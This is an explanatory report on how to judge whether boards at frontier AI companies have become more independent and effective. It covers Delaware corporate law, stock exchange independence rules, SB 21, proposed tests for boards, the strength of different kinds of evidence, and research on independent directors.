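# Judging whether governance at frontier AI companies has improved: board independence and the evidence for it

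## What a company board does and what makes a director independent

Corporate governance is the set of rules and institutions that determine who runs a company and who can overrule them. In most companies, the main check on management is the board of directors, the group legally responsible for overseeing the company and for hiring and dismissing its chief executive. Boards have drawn unusual attention at the frontier AI companies, the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI systems. Some of these companies say their boards have become more independent and better able to restrain management. To judge that claim, readers need to know what a board can do and the several things lawyers mean by "independent".

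### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders put up a company's capital, elect its directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but the board has the authority to manage the business. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, remarks that people like to imagine shareholders run it.

Most large American companies, including OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their internal affairs wherever they operate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board either manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Boards of large companies nearly always leave the managing to executives and direct them. Their directors meet a few times a year, and most have other jobs. They choose the chief executive, set executives' pay, and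 approve the strategy, the budget and the biggest deals. They leave products, hiring and daily operations to the executives.

Dismissing the chief executive is the board's strongest power, and judges are reluctant to overturn a dismissal. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted loyally and with care. The law firm Akin's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under The Business Judgment Rule* (2026) describes a recent example, *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*, in which Delaware's specialist business court upheld a chief executive's removal from a family company after a full trial.

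Delaware law also gives each director the right to inspect company records for purposes connected with the job. In practice, directors mostly see what executives choose to show them. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This protection is reasonable, because nobody could serve on a board without it. But if managers mislead the board, it can fail to hold them in check without its directors being legally at fault.

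Boards do much of their detailed work in committees. The usual ones oversee the accounts (audit), executives' pay (compensation) and the choice of new directors (nominating). A company can add others, such as a safety committee. A Delaware board may delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee, but not the power to change the bylaws.

Shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason, though they usually need cause if directors serve staggered terms. A chief executive who holds most of the votes can therefore dismiss the board that is empowered to dismiss the chief executive.

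### Unequal votes, mission bodies and public benefit corporations

Founders often hold that kind of power without owning most of the company, because a charter can create classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1 percent, for a majority of the votes. Outside shareholders sometimes knowingly agree to this. At The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, shareholders unaffiliated with its founder voted in 2020 to extend the two-class structure until December 2025, according to a Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) ruling.

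When one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, the stock exchanges class the business as a controlled company and exempt it from some of their governance rules. Delaware law defines a "controlling stockholder" more broadly, to include anyone with a right to choose most of the board, and anyone with at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to exercise the power of a majority holder.

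The same legal tools can serve a public purpose. A charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and a nonprofit or a trust can hold that class. A nonprofit has no owners and cannot pay out profits to insiders, but it can control a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group PBC. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors, so the controlled-company rules matter there too. Such a mission body is separate from the ordinary shareholders and has power over the board to protect the stated purpose.

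A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in general only those who together hold at least 2 percent of the shares, so members of the public harmed by the company cannot. Directors also get strong protection when they have balanced the interests in an informed and disinterested way. In *Drakes Landing*, a July 2026 case about the lender MPOWER Financing, the court dismissed a claim by investors that concerned only shareholders' financial interests and did not challenge how a board committee had weighed the other interests, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. Directors of a PBC may put safety ahead of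 profit in a given case, but they don't have to, and the PBC form has no bearing on whether they are independent.

### Independence under the stock exchange rules

The most familiar definition of an independent director comes from the exchanges. Under the NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026), the rulebook of the New York Stock Exchange, a listed company needs a majority of independent directors. The board must determine that each of them has no material relationship with the company, and certain ties rule a director out automatically:

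- employment by the company within the last three years, or a close relative's service as one of its executives in that time;
- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company (to the director or a close relative) in any twelve months of the last three years, leaving aside directors' fees and some deferred pay;
- certain current or recent links to the firm that audits the company;
- an executive post, within three years, at another business where one of this company's current executives sat on the pay committee at the same time;
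- a current job at a business that trades with the company on a large scale, meaning payments in any of the last three years above $1 million or 2 percent of that other business's revenue, whichever is greater.

Nasdaq, the other main American exchange, has a similar list with somewhat different thresholds. The board of a Nasdaq-listed company also decides whether a relationship not on the list would interfere with a director's judgement. Directors therefore assess one another's independence, though against a list that outsiders can read.

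The NYSE requires listed companies to have nominating, compensation and audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. A controlled company must still have the independent audit committee, but it doesn't need the other two committees or a majority of independent directors on its board. A newly listed company has a year to reach an independent majority.

### How Delaware judges decide

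Delaware courts have traditionally judged a director's independence in relation to a particular decision, so someone can be independent for one vote but not another. The courts identify who stood to gain from the decision and consider whether the director's ties to that person would sway the director's judgement.

Delaware courts decide whether a director is independent by looking at the particular facts of each case. In 2003 the Court of Chancery refused to treat two Stanford professors as independent investigators of insider-trading claims at the software company Oracle, because several of the people under investigation had close ties to Stanford, some as donors. A year later the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of Martha Stewart's company were not disqualified by being on friendly terms with her and moving in the same social circles. In 2016 the same court doubted the independence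 of a director of Zynga, a games company, who co-owned a private aeroplane with its controlling shareholder, a tie that no exchange's rules specifically address.

Whether directors are independent can affect how strictly a court reviews a company's deal with its controlling shareholder. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court set out how the law had developed. Judges reviewed such deals for "entire fairness" instead of applying the more lenient business judgment rule, so the defendants had to prove that both the price and the process were fair. These suits were hard to dismiss early and expensive to fight. From 2014, controllers buying out the other shareholders could regain the protection of the business judgment rule, but only by making the deal conditional on approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders. In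 a 2024 Match Group case, the court confirmed that both approvals were also required for other deals in which a controller took a special benefit, and held that every member of the committee had to be independent.

### What SB 21 changed

Delaware's legislature reversed much of that in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the State, acknowledges that its supporters feared companies would move their incorporation to other states and Delaware would lose their fees. Approval by either a committee or the minority shareholders is now enough for most deals with a controller, and only transactions that take a company private still need both. A committee's approval can also stand if one of its members is later found to have been conflicted, as long as most of its disinterested members voted in favour.

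SB 21 also requires courts to presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested in a deal if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria. Where a controlling shareholder is involved, the board must apply the criteria to that shareholder as well. A plaintiff can overturn the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". The fact that an interested person nominated or voted for a director is not, by itself, evidence against that director. The presumption does not apply to companies without listed shares.

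Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the statute within weeks. Clearway had bought a wind-power asset from its majority owner for $117 million, and Rutledge argued that it had overpaid. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), a committee had approved the purchase, and Clearway's board had found the committee's members independent by NYSE standards. The court referred the case to the Delaware Supreme Court, which upheld the parts of SB 21 at issue in February 2026 and held that legislators may change the standards courts use to review such deals.

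Delaware's Court of Chancery has since applied the presumption in *Ayers v. Foley*, a June 2026 decision about a $50 million share grant to a financial company's founder and chairman, and about the directors' own pay. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed part of the suit and let part proceed. Shared board seats, business relationships and joint investments in sports teams were not enough to rebut the presumption, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty* (2026). The judge also applied it outside the deal-approval procedures that many had assumed the legislature wrote it for. As Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)* explains,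 the presumption now counts when a court judges whether a board is impartial enough to decide on suing its own insiders.

Approval by disinterested directors does not always protect a deal in court. In August 2026, in *Dodiya v. Franklin*, the Court of Chancery declined at an early stage to protect the sale of the food company Whole Earth Brands, although a majority of disinterested directors had voted for it. Shareholder approval did not protect the sale either, because the document sent to shareholders had allegedly misdescribed a conflicted director's part in it. But Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) notes that the judge let the claims proceed only against the two conflicted directors. The others faced claims of gross negligence, for which the company's charter excused them from liability.

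SB 21 also narrowed shareholders' access to records, which makes it harder to establish how a board actually behaved. Shareholders with a proper purpose can inspect a defined set of formal records. These include the questionnaires in which directors report their own ties, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21*. To see anything else, shareholders must show a "compelling need" and prove, to a higher standard than most civil claims require, that they cannot achieve their purpose without those particular documents.

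Magistrate Mitchell (2026), in *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, applied the test to the $12.3 billion takeover of a payroll software company. Shareholders suspected that, before the deal was signed, the company's founder and chief executive had discussed staying on as chief executive, which the company had denied. Mitchell found a credible basis for investigating and ordered the company to hand over the financial forecasts its board had reviewed. But Mitchell refused the shareholders access to emails and notes that might have shown whether those discussions took place, even though the board had held closed sessions without separate minutes. A board that keeps few written records is now less exposed to scrutiny by its shareholders, and people who own no shares never had a right to see such records.

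### Directors of nonprofits

A nonprofit's directors owe it care and loyalty, much as company directors do, but their loyalty is to the charitable purpose. There are no shareholders to vote them out or, usually, to sue them. Many nonprofit boards choose their own successors. The state's attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing these duties, but has many other charities to oversee.

A charity director's independence depends mainly on whether the director gains personally from the charity. California, for example, allows no more than 49 percent of a charity's directors to be people it pays for work other than serving on the board, or close relatives of those people. The rule was not written for a charity that controls one of the world's most valuable companies. If the same people sit on both boards, they must serve the charitable purpose as directors of the charity and also weigh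 investors' returns as directors of the company.

### Independent of whom?

The exchange rules have a narrower aim than the word "independent" suggests. In its commentary, the NYSE describes the concern as "independence from management" and says that owning even a significant amount of stock does not by itself disqualify a director. A partner in a venture capital fund with a large stake can therefore count as independent without being independent of investors. Such a director may be willing to dismiss a failing chief executive but still resist delaying a profitable product.

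Founders are a separate problem because they can have influence without a job title or a majority of votes. Lagoumis (2026) recounts how a trial judge found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay award, and cancelled the award. Musk held a little over a fifth of the shares at the time. The Delaware Supreme Court later restored the award, holding that cancellation was the wrong remedy. Under SB 21, a holder with less than a third of the votes and no right to pick most of the board does not count as a controller. A founder's old friend who has never worked for the company or taken its money passes every item on the NYSE's list.

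The NYSE's test automatically disqualifies a business partner's employee when payments exceed 2% of the partner's revenue, so the threshold is high for large partners. If a cloud computing supplier had revenue of $100 billion, an AI developer could pay it $1.9 billion a year without automatically disqualifying one of the supplier's employees from counting as independent. The developer's board would still have to decide, using its own judgement, that the relationship was not material. Conversely, a former employee with no outside interests may fail the test even if every other director has ties to investors or suppliers.

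These distinctions matter more at AI developers than at most companies. Large technology companies have invested billions of dollars in AI developers while also selling them computing power and competing with them, so a director with ties to one of these investors can have several conflicts of interest at once. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes directors' duties as owed to the corporation and its stockholders, but the harms an AI model could cause, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, would fall largely on people who hold no shares. Often only the staff who built a new model know the most important facts about it, such as how it behaved in testing. An outside director needs considerable expertise even to know what to ask, and many of the people with that expertise have worked for AI developers, invested in them or sold to them.

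## Tests for whether a board has improved, and how strong each kind of evidence is

A board has improved if it does better on the same test at a later date. Announcements about governance rarely include a test, and a company can report progress without replacing any directors if it loosens its definition of independence. The seven tests below use questions set in advance. Three of them (appointment, ties and overlap) concern a board's independence, and the other four (information, power, capacity and record) concern its effectiveness, meaning whether it gets the information it needs, has the power to act on it, and does so.

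### Seven tests

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | People outside management choose and remove the directors, and management cannot replace those people | The chief executive or founders can remove directors, or pick the people who do |
| Financial and personal ties | The company publishes each director's shareholdings, employers and close relationships, and none is large enough to sway a vote | Directors hold large stakes or have old friendships with executives, or nobody outside can tell |
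| Overlap | Most of the overseers have no seat on the board of the company they oversee | Largely the same people sit on both boards |
| Information | Some staff or auditors report straight to the board, and the chief executive can neither edit their reports nor dismiss them | Everything reaches the board through executives or people they appoint |
| Power to stop a decision | A written rule lets the board or a committee halt a defined action, such as a model release, before it happens | The board may only advise, or reviews the decision afterwards |
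| Time, expertise, staff and budget | Directors have the hours and knowledge to question a decision, and money to hire their own experts | Part-time directors with no staff read management's summary just before the vote |
| Record | The board can point to a dated case in which it changed or stopped something, or to a rehearsal that outsiders watched | The company can only describe a process |

Who appoints the directors matters most, because whoever can replace them can undo a good result on every other test. Where a trust or nonprofit chooses the directors, it makes sense to ask who chose its members. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve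 the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

The test for ties also covers large shareholdings and old friendships, though neither alone stops a director from counting as independent under the exchange rules. A company that doesn't disclose these ties fails the test, because outsiders can't assess ties they don't know about.

Overlap between boards is less clear-cut. Many directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it controls, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But a director who sits on both boards reads the company's papers and hears its arguments first-hand, so ending the overlap could leave the overseers more independent but less informed. One compromise is a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board.

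A board with no troubling ties can still be poorly informed, because it depends on what executives choose to show it. As a remedy, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends an internal audit team of employees who check whether the company's risk controls work and report to the board instead of to senior management. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that assessment is. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence such a team, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

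In 2024, OpenAI's board relied on staff appointed by the chief executive to learn about the dangers of the company's models. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, noted that the chief executive consulted the board before appointing these staff, who form the Safety Advisory Group and assess those dangers. Caputo suggested that the board ratify appointments to the group, that its members have protection against dismissal, and that the company set aside money for their work. Caputo accepts that these changes would add friction and take resources from other work.

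A board's power to block a decision has to apply before the decision takes effect. For example, a company cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, once it has published them. The power to dismiss the chief executive is a poor substitute for a narrower veto, because few directors would start a leadership crisis to delay one release by three weeks.

A safety committee without its own budget would have to ask the executives it oversees to pay for an outside audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a limited outside audit of one AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a more thorough one that also covers company practices costs $1 million or more. These figures give a rough idea of the budget a board would need.

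Outsiders will often be unable to answer one of these questions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a sensible rule for such gaps when grading AI systems. If evaluators cannot get adequate access to one stage of a system's development or use, the whole system receives the lowest grade, one step below the grade for a system they examined and found substandard. Anyone judging a board can likewise record a missing answer as unknown rather than as a pass. Averaging the seven results would be misleading, since a veto is little use to directors who learn of a problem after the launch.

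### One board, four counts

Suppose a nonprofit with nine directors controls an AI company, and eight of them also sit on the company's board. The table shows how many are independent of the company under successively stricter definitions, with each row adding a condition to those above it.

| Condition | Directors who drop out | Independent directors left |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the exchange rules | The company's chief executive | 8 of 9 |
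| Owns no equity in the company, directly or through a fund | A venture capital partner, an early investor, and a former head of research who left four years ago and kept some shares | 5 of 9 |
| Has no ties to its suppliers | An executive at its cloud computing supplier | 4 of 9 |
| Has no seat on the company's board | A retired university president, a former diplomat and a retailer's former finance chief | 1 of 9 |

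The only remaining director is a computer scientist who studies AI safety. The supplier's executive meets the exchange's independence rules because the company's payments to the supplier are below the rules' threshold and the other directors have judged the relationship immaterial.

The company could truthfully announce that eight of the nine directors are independent, even though only one meets all four conditions. Suppose the venture capital partner resigns, and a retired judge with no shares or supplier ties takes over the partner's seats on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The number of directors who meet the equity condition rises from five to six, which may matter in a vote that pits safety against the share price. But the number who meet all four conditions stays at one, because the judge also sits on both boards, and the nonprofit is no more separate from the company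 it oversees.

Counting the independent directors on the whole board can also miss who makes the decisions. If a three-member committee can halt a release without asking the other directors, its members' ties matter more than the number of independent directors among all nine.

### A person, a date, a number and a stop

Counting seats cannot show what directors did with them. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a standard for answers about that. They wrote in October 2026, after the heads of the largest AI developers had said publicly that AI capabilities were improving too fast. Among other things, they ask developers who inside the company can stop a decision, and who outside it checks the decision. An answer counts only if it contains:

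- a person with defined authority, whom others can later ask why they made the decision (a committee or a job title is not enough);
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will take effect;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged or how long the checking took;
- a stop that someone has used, or tested while independent observers watched, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

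The statement "Our safety committee provides robust oversight of all major launches" leaves out who can halt a release, when they gained that power, and whether they have used it. A company would meet the standard if it said that Maria Lind, the committee's chair, had been able to halt any release since 1 March, and that the committee had reviewed fourteen releases and changed three but had not yet stopped one or rehearsed doing so. This statement is less flattering, but an outsider with access to the committee's records could prove it wrong if it were false.

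The demand for a single named person suits a chief executive better than a board, because directors decide by vote. The nearest equivalent for a board is a record of how each member voted. Three of the authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, and the authors accept that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures would work. Both are reasons for caution about the wider programme, which includes outside supervisors with the power to halt training, but the four requirements are useful without that programme.

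Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that "a count of stops is not a score". A committee that halts many releases may be vigilant, or the company may be sending it a lot of badly prepared work. They put more weight on how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. A committee could inflate that number with trivial edits, so readers also need to know why each decision changed.

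### When nobody has used the veto

A committee that has never used its veto may be doing its job well, because managers who expect it to block a release with weak safeguards will strengthen the safeguards first or hold the release back. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervisors use their milder powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest, and the milder ones work only while banks believe that the strongest might follow. But a committee may also leave its veto unused because it doesn't know what is going on or is unwilling to oppose the chief executive. Switzerland's financial regulator had voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it still hadn't used the strongest by the time the bank collapsed in 2023.

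One year without a veto is only weak evidence about whether a committee is good, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a good committee would use its veto in one year out of five, a captive committee never would, and an outsider initially thinks the two equally likely. After one year without a veto, the chance that the committee is good falls from 50 percent to 44 percent (0.8 divided by 1.8). After five such years it is about 25 percent. But if a good committee deterred managers so well that it needed its veto only once in fifty years, the chance after five years without a veto would still be 47 percent. The result therefore depends on how much deterrence the outsider assumed at the start, which is itself in dispute. And if the company made no decisions worth vetoing in those years, the lack of a veto is no evidence either way.

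Other evidence can distinguish between the two explanations. Committee papers might show that managers withdrew a plan after hard questions, or former staff might describe redoing safety tests because they expected the committee to object. A rehearsal can show whether the committee knows whom to call and how quickly engineers can withdraw a model, but not whether directors would give up a billion dollars of revenue, because everyone involved knows it is a drill.

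Using a power doesn't prove that a board is effective either. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that OpenAI's directors harmed investors and the board's own mission when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023. Altman came back, and the directors most concerned about safety left. That criticism relies on hindsight, and a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Still, anyone judging a board by its record should check whether its decision was later reversed.

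### What a false statement would cost

How much to trust an answer depends partly on where the company gave it. Evidence is stronger when a false statement would have serious consequences or when someone outside the company has checked it. The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Cost of a false statement | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | Mostly embarrassment | Usually nobody outside |
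| Published policy | Mostly embarrassment, unless a law makes the policy binding | Usually nobody outside |
| Charter or bylaws | These are the rules themselves, and a court can undo acts that break them | Courts, if someone with the right to sue does so |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits by investors and penalties from regulators | Lawyers and banks working on a share sale, accountants for the financial statements, and sometimes the regulator's staff |
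| Binding agreement with a regulator | Enforcement action | The regulator, as far as it chooses to look |
| Sworn testimony | Possible prosecution for perjury | Opposing lawyers, through cross-examination |
| Report by a reviewer with access | The reviewer's reputation | The reviewer, using internal records and interviews |

A company can usually rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. The Next Web reported that in 2026 Anthropic changed its published safety policy to commit only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". That change was public, but *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) warns that companies can scale back their internal governance with little visibility to outsiders. Most of the published policies covered by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety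 Frameworks* (2025) did not describe any involvement by directors.

A charter is good evidence of who holds a power, and anyone can obtain a Delaware company's charter from the state. Bylaws and side agreements are harder to get. In October 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), set out which shareholders elected each of the company's seven directors. Four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's agreement was not public, so loops could only presume that it gave shareholders some way to dissolve the trust.

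False statements in securities filings carry a heavier penalty. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The law deters specific false claims more than vague ones, because courts often dismiss suits over general statements, such as a commitment to strong governance, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A prospectus is also written for investors, so it may leave out what other people want to know. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus for management to defer to the board on questions such as releasing a dangerous model.

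An agreement with a regulator creates duties that the company cannot drop on its own. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before they agreed not to oppose its 2025 restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Such an agreement is strong evidence of what a company must do, but it does not show whether the company has complied. The public may never find out unless the regulator checks and publishes its findings.

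Unlike a charter, sworn testimony can show what directors knew in a particular week and what the chief executive told them. But it tends to come years after the events, and it covers only what the lawyers chose to ask.

Reports by reviewers with access are among the strongest evidence only if the reviewer had enough access and enough freedom. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value, so they cannot detect whether its practice differs from its documents. At the next level, they spend months reading decision records and interviewing staff across the company, and they could confirm, for example, that it followed its release procedure for a particular model. Reviewers' independence also varies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing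 Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers control the terms of outside evaluations, whether they invite the evaluators or pay them. A report may deserve less trust than a securities filing if the company chose the reviewer, paid for the work and could block publication.

The kinds of evidence also suit different tests. Charters and regulatory agreements can establish who appoints directors and what directors have the power to stop. Filings disclose many financial ties, and comparing lists of board members shows how many seats overlap. A board's information, capacity and record are much harder to check, because the evidence is in meetings and internal messages that only witnesses and reviewers with access can describe. Outsiders can therefore check whether a board has become more independent far more easily than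 whether it has become more effective.

### Selective disclosure, structure and conduct

A company can mislead readers by choosing which facts to publish. Suppose a safety committee reviewed forty launches in a year, required changes to five, and heard about nine others only after they had happened. An annual report that mentioned only the five changes would be accurate but misleading. The company can prevent this by committing in advance to publish the same set of figures every year, including the total number of launches.

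Few outsiders can insist on that. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed "because they're not required to ...". Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the second of their four levels to notice when a company has reported only its favourable test results. They list deliberate selective disclosure about a company's systems and practices only among the things the fourth level could detect, and in January 2026 they judged that level not yet feasible.

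Many of the true statements that companies publish about governance describe structure, such as a new committee, another outside director or a written veto. Conduct changes when decisions come out differently as a result. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on a long-standing finding in sociology that organisations may adopt structures to look legitimate and then carry on as before. To establish that conduct has changed, an outsider needs to compare similar decisions from before and after the reform and have some reason to think the board caused the difference.

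Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve any tension in favour of financial interest, despite their different structures. This seems too sweeping, because Anthropic has made two decisions that could have cost it money. In 2026 it declared its Mythos model too powerful for public release, and it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web.

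Neither decision is evidence that Anthropic's board was effective, because executives could have made both on their own. To credit the board, an outsider would have to know that the directors pressed for the decisions, or would have insisted on them if the executives had disagreed.

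## What independent directors have achieved outside AI

Companies in other industries have had independent directors for decades, and since 2002 American rules have required many of these companies to appoint more. Economists have used that change to study whether such directors improve a company's results. Lawsuits have revealed what a few boards did before fatal accidents. One ice cream maker had a board majority that its owner could not dismiss.

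### Independence and profit

The early evidence was discouraging. *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) followed 934 of the largest American companies from 1985 to 1995. It scored each board by subtracting its share of insiders from its share of independent directors, so a board of ten with seven independent directors and two insiders would score 0.5. Companies with higher scores did not perform better. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

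That last pattern makes simple comparisons hard to interpret. If struggling companies are the ones that add independent directors, those directors will tend to be found at companies with poor results, even where they do some good.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, got around this problem by studying companies that were required to make their boards more independent. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron (where eleven of the fourteen directors had been independent) and other companies. The Act required listed companies to fill their audit committees entirely with independent directors, and the exchanges soon began to require an independent majority on the whole board. Companies that already complied could keep their boards as they were, while the others had to change theirs whether or not business was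 going well.

An earlier draft of the paper, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), describes the method in detail. The sample covered 2,897 companies, 36 percent of which did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000. By 2005 the share of outside directors at those companies had risen about 11 percentage points more than at the rest. The researchers used only this forced part of the change to explain how performance changed over the same five years.

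They also used stock analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand. A company scored as harder to understand if few analysts followed it, or if their forecasts disagreed or turned out to be wrong. Across all companies, adding outside directors had no clear effect, but the researchers found large effects in opposite directions depending on how hard the company was to understand. The table gives the draft's estimates for a rise of ten percentage points in the share of outside directors.

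| Measure, 2000 to 2005 | Companies easy for outsiders to understand | Companies hard for outsiders to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly operating profit as a share of assets | Up 2.9 percentage points | Down 3.9 percentage points |
| Market value relative to the book value of assets | Up 19 percent | Down 31 percent |
| Shareholders' total return | About 88 percentage points higher | About 69 percentage points lower |

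The average board in the sample had ten members, so ten percentage points amounts to one director. One new director is unlikely to have moved profit by three or four percent of assets when average profit was about 15 percent of assets. The direction of these estimates is more credible than their size, and the published version reports the same direction. The draft's equation also doesn't separately account for the possibility that hard-to-understand companies had a worse few years for other reasons. If many of them were technology companies, the end of the dot-com boom would have hurt them regardless of who sat on their boards.

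Some companies satisfied the new rules without replacing any directors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) explains that the rules' definition of independence allowed some directors to be reclassified from non-independent to independent. Their ties to management had not changed, so at these companies only the official count of independent directors rose.

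Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Corporate boards and firm performance*, which pools 148 studies from 31 countries, reports a significant positive effect of board independence. But *Board of director effectiveness and informal institutions* says that neither individual studies nor earlier pooled analyses had found a substantial link, and argues that the effect depends on a country's institutions. Both could be right, because an effect can be statistically clear and still too small to matter much. *A Survey of Recent Evidence on Boards of Directors and CEO Incentives* is more favourable, and says newer research designs make it easier to tell cause from coincidence.

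Bhagat and Bolton (2013), in *Director Ownership, Governance, and Performance*, found that independent boards were associated with worse operating performance before 2002 and better afterwards. They propose measuring good governance by the dollar value of the shares that directors own instead. This makes sense for an investor who wants directors to care about the share price. But large shareholdings count against a director whose board is supposed to put safety ahead of profit, so the measure could rank the worse of these boards higher.

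It also seems to matter who the independent directors are. In *Powerful Independent Directors*, Fogel, Ma and Morck (2014) examined how companies' market value changed when independent directors died suddenly. It fell significantly when the director had been powerful, as measured by their position in business and social networks, but not when other independent directors died. One reading is that investors expect little from a director who meets the stock exchange's independence rules but lacks the standing to oppose a chief executive.

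Studies of misconduct are closer to the public's concerns than studies of profit. In the *Journal of Management*, Neville, Byron and colleagues pooled earlier research and found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. The strength of the link varied with the type of independence (of the whole board, of the audit committee, or between chair and chief executive), and it was stronger in less corrupt countries. According to Lehigh University's summary, the misconduct included accounting fraud, breaches of regulations and price-fixing. This is the most encouraging result for supporters of independent boards, but it is a correlation, and well-behaved companies may be more willing to appoint independent directors. Most of these offences also break existing rules, whereas an AI developer may have to decide about a danger that no rule yet covers.

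### When outsiders struggle to understand the risks

AI developers look like the companies in the right-hand column of the table, because often only the staff who built a model know how it behaved in testing. If Duchin and colleagues' finding applied to AI developers, adding outsiders to their boards could make the boards' decisions worse.

There are good reasons to doubt that this finding carries over neatly to AI companies. The researchers measured how well analysts could forecast earnings, which takes different knowledge from understanding what a model can do. Dozens of analysts might follow a listed AI developer and predict its revenue accurately while knowing almost nothing about its safety tests. A private developer has few analysts or none, but its directors may still be well informed. The companies in the study were also all large and American, and the rules forced the change on them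 during one unusual five-year period.

A bigger difficulty is that the study measures success by profit. Outside directors might delay a model for three months because it helped testers plan a cyberattack. If the danger was real, the public would benefit, but the company would lose three months of revenue, and the delay would count as a failure in data like these. A company's accounts also wouldn't record an accident that its directors had prevented.

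Even if the result does apply to AI developers, they could make it easier for outside directors to learn what is going on rather than have fewer of them. One way is to have an internal audit team that reports to the board, as Schuett recommends. The study gives some support to the view that independence without information does little good and may do harm, but it doesn't show how much information would be enough.

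### Blue Bell and Boeing

Board records can sometimes show whether directors were watching a safety risk, and shareholders in Delaware companies have a way to obtain them. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors can be personally liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignored its warnings. Judges regard this as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff (Boeing ruling, quoted in Mondaq, 2021). Shareholders must plead specific facts before they can question witnesses, so they often begin by demanding the board's minutes and papers.

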